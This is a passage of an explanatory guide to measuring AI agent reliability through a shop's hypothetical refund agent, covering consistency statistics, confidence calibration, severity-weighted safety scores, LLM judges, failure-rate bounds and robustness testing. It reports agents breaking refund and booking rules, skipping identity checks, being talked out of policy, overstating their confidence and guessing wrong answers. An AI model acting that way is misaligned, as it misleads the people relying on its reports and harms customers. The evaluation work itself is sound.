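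Outcome consistency is useful only alongside a success rate, because an agent that fails most of its tasks can still score high on it. On the Princeton tracker, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of its tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while another agent completes 71.1% and has a consistency of 0.71.

The score also tends to be too high when a task is run only a few times. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures. Over many sets of five runs, the score would be 1 in about 6% of sets, 0.36 in 31% and 0.04 in 63%, which averages 0.2. With ten runs, the average would be 0.1. Correcting for this would lower the refund agent's score from 0.885 to about 0.856. Because the number of runs affects the score, it is best to compare scores only when they are based on the same number of runs.

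Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as independent of it. An agent that succeeds in half of its runs can score anything from 0 to 1, but one that succeeds in 91.2% of them can't score below 0.68, however its failures are distributed. Part of any improvement in outcome consistency may therefore come from higher accuracy.

Older scores use the metric's first formula, which contained a statistical error that gave a task zero unless all its runs had the same outcome. Princeton's *Methodology*, a web page that explains the metrics, shows the old formula. That formula would give the refund agent 0.84, so a buyer comparing published scores needs to know which formula produced each one.

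Two runs can reach the same outcome by different routes. Trajectory consistency compares the actions in each pair of runs using two scores. The distribution score compares how often each type of action occurs. The sequence score compares the order of actions by counting the edits needed to turn one list into the other. Suppose the refund agent looks up an order, pays the refund and emails the customer in one run, but sends the email before paying in another. The mix of actions is identical, so the distribution score is 1. Turning one list into the other takes two edits for three actions, so the sequence score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The order matters because the payment tool may reject a refund that the agent has already promised by email.

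Every agent on the Princeton tracker scores higher on distribution (0.77 to 0.90) than on sequence (0.58 to 0.78). Agents choose similar actions each time but vary the order, a pattern Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". The varying order makes the shop's audits harder, but a low sequence score doesn't necessarily mean the agent is making mistakes.

Resource consistency measures how much the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs. For each resource, the tester divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean, then averages these ratios and takes the exponential of the negative average. If the refund agent's runs cost 4 cents on average with a standard deviation of 1 cent, the ratio for cost is 0.25, which on its own gives a score of 0.78. Agents on the tracker score between 0.68 and 0.81, so their resource use typically varies by roughly 20% to 40% of the mean.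 The paper says this comparison covers only successful runs, but the methodology page includes failed ones, so anyone who reports the score should state which runs it covers.

### More tasks or more runs?

The refund agent's pass@1 of 0.912 comes from 250 runs, but the runs are not 250 independent pieces of evidence about how it would handle new requests. Milletarì and Kundu explain how to calculate the uncertainty.

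Suppose there are *M* tasks with *N* runs each. Every task has a true success probability ρ, which the tester can't observe directly. A single run scores 1 or 0, with variance ρ(1 − ρ), so the average of *N* runs varies around ρ with variance ρ(1 − ρ) ÷ *N*. The probabilities also differ from task to task, because some tasks are harder than others. Call the variance of these differences τ², and let *w* be the average of ρ(1 − ρ) over tasks. If the tester drew the tasks at random from the agent's real work, the two sources of variance add up, and averaging over *M* tasks divides the total by *M*:

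variance of pass@1 = (τ² + *w* ÷ *N*) ÷ *M*

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Running each task more times reduces only the term with *w*, the run-to-run noise, while adding more tasks reduces both terms.

For the refund agent, the variance of the 50 observed success rates is 0.0525, which contains both terms. The disagreements within tasks give an estimate of 0.036 for *w*, or 0.0072 after division by five runs. That leaves about 0.0453 for τ², so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. The standard error is the square root of 0.0525 ÷ 50, or about 0.032, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.85 to 0.98. The same figures predict what other designs would achieve:

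| Design | Total runs | Standard error of pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 run each | 50 | 0.040 |
| 50 tasks, 5 runs each | 250 | 0.032 |
| 50 tasks, 20 runs each | 1,000 | 0.031 |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 500 | 0.023 |
| 250 tasks, 1 run each | 250 | 0.018 |

Going from five runs per task to twenty adds 750 runs but barely reduces the error. Even with unlimited runs, the error for 50 tasks would still be 0.030. Spreading the original 250 runs over 250 different tasks would nearly halve the error, but one run per task can't measure consistency. A team that wants both a smaller error and a measure of consistency should run many tasks a few times each.

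A common mistake is to treat all 250 runs as separate tasks. This gives the refund agent a standard error of 0.018, which makes the result look far more certain than it is. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the same mistake reduced the standard error from 0.073 to 0.025.

More runs do help when the question is only about these 50 tasks, such as whether a new version of the agent does better on them. Differences in difficulty between tasks then no longer add to the uncertainty, so the standard error falls to 0.012. With the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the shop would need about five runs per task of each version to detect a gain of 5 percentage points, and about 29 to detect a gain of 2.

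An alternative is to compare the versions task by task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count the tasks that change from unreliable to fully reliable and those that change the other way, then use McNemar's test to assess whether the imbalance could be due to chance. If a new refund agent gains full reliability on six tasks and loses it on one, an exact form of the test gives a 12.5% probability of an imbalance at least that large when there is no real difference. The shop should therefore collect more evidence before concluding that the new agent is more reliable.

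None of these calculations corrects for an unrepresentative set of tasks. If the shop built its 50 tasks from past failures, as Anthropic recommends for a first test, then 0.912 describes performance on difficult cases, and extra runs would only measure that performance more precisely.

### How much agents vary in practice

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest measurement of run-to-run noise among these studies, with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, and ran each combination through the whole benchmark ten times. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points based on a single pass through the benchmark, and a gain that small can be due to chance. At the typical level of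 noise, detecting a true gain of 2 points took nine passes for each agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point took 36.

An average over 500 tasks hides much larger variation on individual tasks. In the same study, DeepSWE-preview in one of the harnesses solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% in all five. The computer-use agent that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of its desktop tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% in all ten.

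Long tasks add the risk that an agent doesn't finish. Wiedmann and colleagues asked agents to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the distances of galaxies from images. They varied the instructions, reasoning, self-checking, time limit and model, and ran each of 432 configurations five times on each of four tasks. Across the four tasks, 42% of the configurations finished in some runs but not others, and the share ranged from 18% to 72% depending on the task.

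Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained 46% of the variation in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 54%. Averaging five runs raises the share explained by configuration to about 81%, which fits the researchers' conclusion that about five runs are enough, on average, to tell configurations apart. Even with five runs, the score of any single configuration remains quite uncertain.

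The Princeton study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. It ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency remains low, and that overall reliability has improved much less than accuracy.

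The best agents do somewhat better on the tracker. The four most accurate have outcome consistencies of 0.81 to 0.87, while all but one of the others lie between 0.55 and 0.73. An agent would score 0.87 if it failed one run in five on a fifth of its tasks and was perfectly consistent on the rest. That is an improvement, but it's still a lot of inconsistency for an agent that handles money unattended.

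Newer models are very consistent on short, simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to answer all four variants correctly in four runs each, 16 correct answers in total.

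Most of that drop came from requiring success on several different questions, which lowers any score that isn't perfect, rather than from inconsistency between identical runs. When Kelly and colleagues repeated a single question four times, the same five models still got all four answers right on 94% to 97.5% of questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the other half from answers that changed between runs.

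How missing answers are counted also matters under such a strict rule, because one refusal fails the whole family. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time. Kelly and colleagues counted these refusals as failures and gave it 63.0%. Counting them as correct would have raised its score to 67.4%.

These scores call for some caution because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The models also answered in a single turn without tools, so the results don't describe agents at work. Individual volunteers answered about 91% of the original questions correctly, but they didn't repeat the questions 16 times.

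Current agents are much less consistent on long tasks. Sediqin and colleagues analysed five runs per task on Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 command-line tasks. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Depending on the agent, 27% to 42% of tasks had both successful and failed runs. The contrast with the short questions suggests that task length and difficulty affect consistency at least as much as how recent the model is.

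Running a task five times doesn't settle whether an agent's results on it are unstable. Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 87 professional tasks from another benchmark, and 25% of the tasks changed result band (pass, partial or fail) between runs. They then repeated the test on 50 of those tasks with the same configuration. At the earlier rate, about 13 would have been unstable, but 23 were. A team that finds ten inconsistent tasks may therefore find a different set when it repeats the test.

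### Wrong answer keys

All these measures assume that the grader has the right answer. But other researchers found flawed answers or ambiguous instructions in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. On those tasks, all the agents were more accurate and their confidence better matched their results, but their consistency didn't reliably improve.

Correcting a wrong answer key might not change outcome consistency, because the formula counts five failures as perfectly consistent, just like five successes. Suppose the shop discovers that the key for the two tasks the refund agent "always failed" was based on an old refund policy, and that the agent was right in all five runs of each. Correcting the key raises pass@1 from 0.912 to 0.952, pass^5 from 0.80 to 0.84 and pass@5 from 0.96 to 1, while outcome consistency stays at 0.885.

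Tasks that fail on every run are the natural place to look for errors in the answer key. But a tester who checks only failures can only correct the score upwards. When Sediqin and colleagues reran the graders for 97 tasks on the agents' saved work, two to nine recorded passes per model became failures, while only one or two recorded failures became passes.

Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of the 251 families of questions in their final audit because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task. The shop has only 50 tasks, so two members of staff can independently work out the correct outcome for each before either sees what the agent did. If they later find a mistake in the answer key, they should regrade all the saved runs, including those of earlier versions, to keep old and new scores comparable.

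## Testing whether an agent knows when it will fail, and how bad its failures are

The refund agent failed in 22 of its 250 test runs. The shop knows which ones because it has an answer key for the tests, but it has none for live customers' requests. If the agent's confidence predicted its failures well, staff could check only the doubtful refunds. The shop also needs to know how much damage uncaught failures do.

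### Asking the agent how sure it is

The simplest way to collect an agent's confidence is to ask for it. At the end of each run in the Princeton study, the harness sent the agent one more message, with the whole conversation still in its context. The message told the agent to consider whether it had encountered errors, completed every step and understood the task, and then to reply with a number from 0 to 100, which Rabanser and colleagues divided by 100. When a reply contained no usable number, their software substituted an estimate based on the errors in the run. A tester who copies the method should count these substitutes separately, because they don't measure the agent's judgement.

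*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes a more elaborate method, which collects signals of confidence along the whole trace and trains a small statistical model to turn them into a forecast. That model needs graded runs to train on, and the refund agent's test has only 22 failures. Rabanser and colleagues chose to ask the agent how confident it is because companies that rent a model usually can't see its internal probabilities.

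Asking the refund agent for its confidence at the end of the run is too late, because the money has already left the account. The harness should ask just before the agent calls the payment tool. The instructions around the question should also match those in the live system, since they can change the agent's answer. *The Confidence Game* (2026) tested an agent that got 73% of maths questions right. The agent overstated its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when asked for its confidence directly, and by about 19 points when asked within a game about delegating work to an AI. Among answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more, 87% were right under direct questioning and 74% in the game.

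### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, it should succeed in about 80% of the runs it rates at 0.8. To measure this, the tester sorts the runs into ten confidence bands and finds the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of runs that succeeded. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, with each band weighted by its number of runs.

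Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. The tester takes every possible pair of one successful run and one failed run, and counts how often the successful run had the higher confidence. A tie counts as half. Perfect separation scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. (The formula printed in the Princeton paper gives no credit for ties, while Princeton's methodology page gives half, so an agent that always reports the same number would score 0 under one and 0.5 under the other.)

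The Brier score combines the two. If *c* is the agent's confidence in a run and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better, so the Princeton group subtracts it from 1 and uses the result as its whole score for predictability.

Suppose three agents each succeed in 90 of 100 runs, and each reports its estimated chance of success on every run. Agent A always reports 0.9. Agent B reports 1.0 on 80 runs, all of which succeed, and 0.5 on the other 20, half of which succeed. Agent C always reports 1.0.

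| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 1 − Brier score | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Failures that staff find by checking the 20 least confident runs | 2 on average | 10 | 2 on average |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, so its predictability score is 0.91. But its confidence doesn't show which runs to check, so staff can do no better than picking 20 at random. Checking 20 of agent B's runs finds every failure, yet its predictability score is only 0.04 higher.

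An agent that always reports its average success rate as its confidence also gets a higher predictability score by becoming more accurate. It would score 0.75 with a success rate of 50% and 0.91 with a success rate of 90%, but it couldn't identify which runs would fail in either case. The refund agent, which succeeds in 91.2% of its runs, would score 0.92 this way. The shop should treat 0.92 as the baseline and check discrimination separately before relying on the agent to flag its own mistakes.

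### How well agents predict their failures

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models, but that the improvement is uneven. On GAIA's general-assistant tasks, several agents were fairly well calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to underestimate its chances of success. On τ-bench's airline tasks, which are much closer to the refund agent's work, every agent was severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models did somewhat better.

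Discrimination has improved less. On GAIA it stagnated, and some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues write that it has generally improved on τ-bench, but they also ranked the runs by confidence and checked whether accuracy rose when they kept only the most confident ones. For most models on τ-bench, this worked no better than keeping runs at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly. With most of these models, a shop that sent the least confident refunds to staff would do little better than picking refunds at random.

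Programming agents show a similar weakness. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues gave three models from late 2025 the same 100 software problems, then asked a second copy of each model to estimate the probability that the finished work was correct. The average estimates were 73%, 77% and 61%, while the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Discrimination was between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, although the second copy had less information. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but one explanation Kaddour and colleagues offer is that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer.

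They also tried telling the reviewer to look for bugs before stating its confidence. This reduced overconfidence for all three models and roughly doubled the cost of a review. The OpenAI model's confidence fell by about the same amount on good and bad work, so it got no better at ranking good work above bad. A simple numerical correction, fitted to past results, calibrated that model's original estimates far better. The other two models' confidence fell more on bad work, as it should, but again the sample was too small to be sure.

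Overconfidence is therefore the easier problem to fix. If the refund agent reports 95% confidence but succeeds 80% of the time, the shop can relabel 95% as 80%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of correction before treating an agent's confidence as a probability. But relabelling keeps the runs in the same order, so it can't separate good refunds from bad ones that were given the same number. Extra reasoning doesn't seem to help much with overconfidence. When Wiedmann and colleagues asked agents to predict their own scores, more reasoning had virtually no effect on the error, while more detailed information about the task reduced it.

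### How often models guess

Newer models have taken a related test of whether a model admits that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a benchmark of factual questions that a model can answer or decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. This measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have declined.

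The rates vary widely, and high capability doesn't guarantee a willingness to decline. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October 2026 rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. For November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

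These hallucination rates are easy to misread because they are percentages of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its published scores imply a hallucination rate of about 57%. That is 57% of the remaining 21%, so it gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% correctly and has a hallucination rate of about 11%, so it gives wrong answers to about 5% of all questions. The models differ by about 46 percentage points in hallucination rate but only about 7 in the share of all questions answered wrongly, and Fable 5.2 also answers many more questions correctly.

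The benchmark tests recall of facts, so it can't predict how an agent will behave when it can look things up. The refund agent doesn't need to remember an order, because it can look it up with a tool. The shop can test the equivalent behaviour by including requests with a missing or ambiguous order number, and counting how often the agent asks for the number and how often it picks an order and refunds it.

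### Measuring how bad the failures are

Even perfectly calibrated confidence measures only the chance of a mistake, not its severity. A 10% chance of wrongly paying $5 costs the shop 50 cents on average, while the same chance of wrongly paying $95 costs $9.50. Some mistakes, such as leaking an address, have no obvious dollar cost.

The Princeton safety score accounts for severity by multiplying the violation rate by a severity weight. Suppose one version of the refund agent pays a refund twice in 2% of tasks, a violation with a weight of 0.5. Another version emails the shop's customer list to a stranger in 1% of tasks, a violation with a weight of 1.0, so the product is 0.01 for both versions.

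1 − (0.02 × 0.5) = 0.99

1 − (0.01 × 1.0) = 0.99

The scores are equal, but the shop can absorb a few duplicate payments and can't recall the email. The violation rate alone is misleading here, because the version that leaks the list has the lower rate. To tell the two apart, a buyer needs the number of violations at each level of severity and a description of the worst one. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the same research group asked the US standards agency to recommend that evaluators report worst cases and the distribution of severity as well as averages.

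The weights also reflect a judgement that the shop may not share. For payments, the shop can skip the weights and report the number of wrong refunds, their total value and the largest single loss.

On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues checked whether agents changed bookings without authority, got amounts wrong, skipped identity checks or let customers talk them out of a policy. The most recent models broke these rules far less often than older ones. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and severe ones were rare. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund, and handling refunds is the refund agent's job. Each model made only five runs on each of 26 tasks, so the test gives only a rough estimate of how rare severe violations are.

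### Language models as judges

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced those violation counts. It received the full trace of each run and a list of rules, and for each rule it judged whether the agent had broken it, quoted the evidence and rated the severity. A model can check thousands of traces this way and detect failures that a comparison of databases would miss, such as a skipped identity check. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of judge has reliability problems of its own, and they list human validation as future work.

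Rare violations are especially hard to count with an imperfect judge. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 contain a violation, and the judge catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the clean runs. It will flag 8 runs with violations and about 20 clean ones, so the reported rate will be 2.8% when the true rate is 1%. If the agent improves until it never breaks a rule, the judge will still report a rate of 2%.

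Staff can remove the false alarms by reading all 28 flagged runs. Finding the 2 violations the judge missed is harder, because they are among 972 unflagged runs and a sample of 100 would probably contain neither. A better check is to give the judge traces with planted violations and count how many it flags.

Severity ratings depend on the cutoffs the scorer chooses. The Princeton judge rated errors from 0 to 10, and its instructions defined 6 to 8 as "high", with the exposure of personal data as an example. The scoring software, however, classed scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium and gave them a weight of 0.5. A privacy breach the judge rated high would therefore have counted half as much as a reader might expect. The shop should decide in advance how much weight each kind of violation gets, use the same judge for every version it compares, and regrade the saved traces if it changes the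 judge.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the refund agent made no unauthorised refund in any of its 250 runs. This doesn't show that it never will. If the true failure rate is ε and the runs are independent, the chance of *N* clean runs in a row is (1 − ε) to the power *N*. The 95% upper bound is the value of ε at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − ε)^*N* = 0.05

Any higher failure rate would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. This limit is approximately 3 ÷ *N*, a formula known as the rule of three.

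| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the 250 runs are independent, the bound is about 1.2%. But they repeat only 50 tasks, and repeating those tasks won't reveal a fault triggered by an unusual request that resembles none of them. Counting only the tasks as independent gives a bound of about 5.8%. The cautious choice is to report the higher figure, or both. The twenty correct refunds that convinced the manager ruled out only failure rates above 14%.

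To support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 runs, the shop needs 2,995 runs without a failure on independently chosen requests. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs on average would complete 250 runs without failing 78% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to public benchmarks for harmful output. The largest it covers has 2,100 prompts, too few to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 even with a perfect result.

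Any failure during testing increases the number of runs needed. Showing a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes 2,995 runs if none fail and about 4,740 if one does. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses a looser standard, a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence, which takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. The tester should set the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps adding runs until the result looks acceptable has more than a 5% chance of approving an agent that fails too often.

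Suppliers often leave out information a buyer needs for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if it comes without a denominator or a rounding rule. One failure in 250 runs is 0.4%, which rounds to 0%.

Small failure rates also add up over many refunds. An agent that fails once in 1,000 refunds and handles 1,000 a month has a 63% chance of at least one failure in any given month. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the failure is, so other industries set their targets by severity. Aviation tolerates minor faults far more often than catastrophic ones, for which its target is less than one per billion flight hours. Supporting that target by counting failures alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or some 340,000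 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

No test programme could produce that record, so these industries also rely on knowledge of how their systems work. Nuclear analysts, for example, work out how likely each kind of plant failure is and what its consequences would be, such as radiation doses. Nobody can yet do this for a language model because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, the field has no settled catalogue of the ways agents fail. A refund error is far less serious than a plane crash, so the shop doesn't need aviation's number, but it can still set stricter limits for more serious kinds of failure, as these industries do.

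### Getting evidence about rare failures

Choosing tests by severity makes each run more informative. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts established engineering methods that list possible failures with their causes and consequences, then use deliberately stressful tests to bring out the rare, severe ones. The shop might decide that its most serious realistic failure is paying someone who has already had a refund, and that 2% of customers ask for a second one. If the agent handles 59 different requests of this kind correctly, the shop can rule out a failure rate above 5% for them. Since they make up 2% of all requests, such failures would affect at most 0.1% of the total. Random sampling would take 2,995 runs to establish the same limit.

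The saving depends on the 2% being right and on this failure not occurring with other customers. The shop therefore still needs to test the agent on some randomly chosen requests to look for failures it didn't think of, and it has to report the two sets of results separately.

Staged release tests the agent with real customers while limiting the damage. At first, the agent could propose refunds for staff to approve or reject. Later it could pay small refunds alone, with a limit in the payment tool to cap each loss, and then larger ones. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a problem with giving an agent more freedom after enough clean runs under review. If the reviewers stop the bad cases, a clean run may reflect their work rather than the agent's reliability, and the failure rate could rise as soon as they leave. The shop can avoid this by recording each proposal before review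 and counting every one that staff reject or correct as a failure of the agent. With 300 proposals and no corrections, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, provided the reviewers would have noticed a mistake. The shop can check this by adding a few wrong proposals to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Monitoring has to continue after the reviewers step back. Pan and colleagues stress that calculating an incident rate requires recording exposure, such as the number of tool calls or hours of work, as well as incidents. Three wrong refunds in a month is an error rate of 3% if the agent paid 100 refunds, but 0.03% if it paid 10,000. Random audits are a better way to count these errors than complaints, because customers who receive too much money seldom write in. If staff check 100 randomly chosen refunds a week and find no mistakes, after 30 weeks they will have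 enough evidence to support an error rate of at most one in 1,000.

Thirty weeks is a long time for an AI system to stay the same, and Pan and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make such evidence out of date. If the supplier replaces the model in week 20, the 2,000 clean refunds are evidence about an agent that the shop no longer uses.

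## Testing robustness to changed conditions and faulty tools

The tests so far repeat the refund agent's 50 requests under fixed conditions. After launch, customers will word their requests differently, a software update will rename a field, and the order database will sometimes fail to respond. A robustness test deliberately introduces changes like these and measures how far the success rate falls.

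### What "out of distribution" means for an agent

A case is out of distribution if it is unlike those that developers used to train or test a system. For a program that labels photographs, only the photographs can be unfamiliar. An agent also relies on tools, records and written procedures, and any of these can change while the customers' requests stay the same. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentPerturb* that an agent's actions also affect what it sees next. One odd result early in a run can therefore lead the agent into a situation that no test covered.

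A shop that rents its model can't see the training data, so it can tell whether a request is unlike its own 50 tasks but not whether it is new to the model. The practical approach is to apply perturbations to those tasks. Perturbations are controlled changes that leave the right outcome the same, so the tester can reuse the answer key but has to check that it still applies after each change.

### Where a change can enter

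Testers can reword the user's request. For example, "I would like a refund for order 4417, which arrived damaged" might become "hi 4417 came smashed, can i get my money back". In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five such variants of every task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. To check that a variant keeps the original details, someone who hasn't seen the original can write down the order number and the complaint, and the tester compares them with the original. When a change removes a detail such as the order number, Xu and colleagues keep the original answer key, but their simulated user supplies the detail only when the agent asks.

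An update might change a tool's description, for example by renaming the field "order_id" to "orderId". The Princeton harness translates the new names back before each call, so the tool itself works as before. A tester can confirm this by replaying a known correct series of calls through the changed interface and comparing the end states. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark with simulated online services, uses a similar replay to show that each task has a solution.

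A tool's reply can arrive in a new format, cut short, out of date or wrong. When a test removes information from a reply, a person should check whether they can still work out the answer from what remains. In *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), an annotator tried this on 60 replies with evidence removed. From the altered reply alone, the annotator could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 cases of light removal, 14 of 20 medium cases and 7 of 20 heavy ones.

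**The environment's state** can change. The payment service may be down, or a staff member may already have refunded the order. Such changes often alter the right outcome. If the service is down all day, the agent should hand the request to staff. For this reason, *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts three responses as recovery: retrying after a temporary fault, switching to another route, and stopping when no route is left.

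A difficult case for the shop is a payment call that times out after the money has gone. An agent that retries without first checking the account pays twice. The tester should write down the right outcome for each fault before the test and make sure the agent has some way to reach it. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) applies the same rule, so every fault in its benchmark leaves at least one way to recover.

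### Running the test

The tester starts with baseline runs in the configuration the shop plans to use. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two fault-free runs of the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time. A tester who attributed every difference from a single baseline run to the fault would have mistaken a lot of ordinary variation for the fault's effects.

Next, the tester applies one perturbation at a time. If a run combines a reworded request with a failing tool and the agent gets the task wrong, the tester can't tell which change caused the error. Xu and colleagues perturbed one source of information per run. They gave each model 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks and tried 12 kinds of change on every task, for 300 perturbed runs per benchmark.

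The tester also has to confirm that the agent encountered the fault. Two of the four fault types in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* occurred in only 71% and 74% of trials, because they depended on the agent calling the affected tool. Zhu and colleagues avoid most of this problem by attaching the fault to whichever of several equivalent tools the agent picks.

A published fault rate can be much higher than the rate at which faults reach the agent. The Princeton study injected faults into 20% of calls, but according to its pseudocode, the harness makes up to three recovery attempts, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it passes the error to the agent. All three attempts fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only about 2% of calls reach the agent as faults. An agent that makes three calls per run would meet a fault in about 6% of runs. Even if it gave up at every fault,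 it would keep about 94% of its baseline success rate.

At the other extreme, *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the first tool call fail in every run that tests runtime errors. This failure rate is unrealistic, but it gives far more evidence about how the agent responds. The shop can force faults in the same way, then multiply the share that the agent mishandles by the real fault rate from its logs. If one payment call in 200 times out and the agent mishandles 30% of timeouts, the mistake affects 0.15% of payments.

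Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of perturbations on seven models. At medium strength, the average success rate was 0.448 with both perturbations and 0.621 with only the harder one in each pair. Part of that gap is expected, because the agent has to cope with both changes. If the two changes acted independently, the success rate would be roughly 0.55, the product of their separate rates. At the highest strength, the same calculation gives about 0.21 and the measured rate was 0.200, so there is little sign of extra interaction there. A shop can't test every pair, so it should start with changes that share a cause, such as an update that renames fields and also slows the server.

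### Measuring the drop

Rabanser and colleagues summarise each kind of perturbation with an accuracy ratio, capped at 1:

robustness = min(accuracy when perturbed ÷ accuracy at baseline, 1)

Suppose the refund agent attempts each of its 50 tasks once under baseline conditions and passes 46, then passes 43 when customers' messages contain typos and slang. The ratio is 43 ÷ 46, or 0.935.

A weak agent can get a high ratio, since one that passes the same 10 tasks in both conditions scores a perfect 1. Capping the ratio at 1 also lowers its average, because the cap removes chance gains but not chance losses. If an agent passed 46 tasks under normal conditions, then 44 and 48 in two tests with a harmless perturbation, its capped ratios would average 0.978 rather than 1. The ratio also doesn't measure how many more tokens an agent uses to succeed under changed conditions. Xu and colleagues found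 that one model, Hunyuan-3-High, used 73% more tokens on average in successful runs when they perturbed its tasks. The median hardly changed, so a few runs with very high token use caused the increase.

For the shop, the main weakness is that the ratio doesn't reveal which tasks changed. At least two patterns fit the refund agent's result:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both times | 43 | 41 |
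| Lost: passed only at baseline | 3 | 5 |
| Gained: passed only when perturbed | 0 | 2 |
| Failed both times | 4 | 2 |
| Accuracy ratio | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| Two-sided p-value, exact McNemar test | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The tester can use McNemar's test, as when comparing two versions of an agent. The test ignores tasks whose result stayed the same. If the perturbation had no effect, each remaining task would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. For pattern A, the probability that all three remaining tasks would go the same way is then 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. For pattern B, the probability that at least five of seven would go the same way is 2 × 29/128, or about 0.45. Neither pattern is distinguishable from noise at the usual 5% threshold. With no gains, the shop would need six losses to get below that threshold, since 2 × (1/2)⁶ is about 0.031.

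The agent's earlier repeated runs also suggest that run-to-run variation alone could explain three changed results. The estimated variance between those runs was 0.036 per task, so two identical baseline runs would disagree on an average of 2 × 0.036 × 50 = 3.6 tasks.

This doesn't prove the agent is robust, because a test this small would miss many real drops. If the same proportions held in a larger test, 100 tasks would be enough to detect pattern A and 200 to detect pattern B. Running the 50 tasks five times in each condition is cheaper, and is enough to detect a drop of about 5 percentage points on those tasks if the perturbed runs are about as noisy as the baseline.

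### What the benchmarks found

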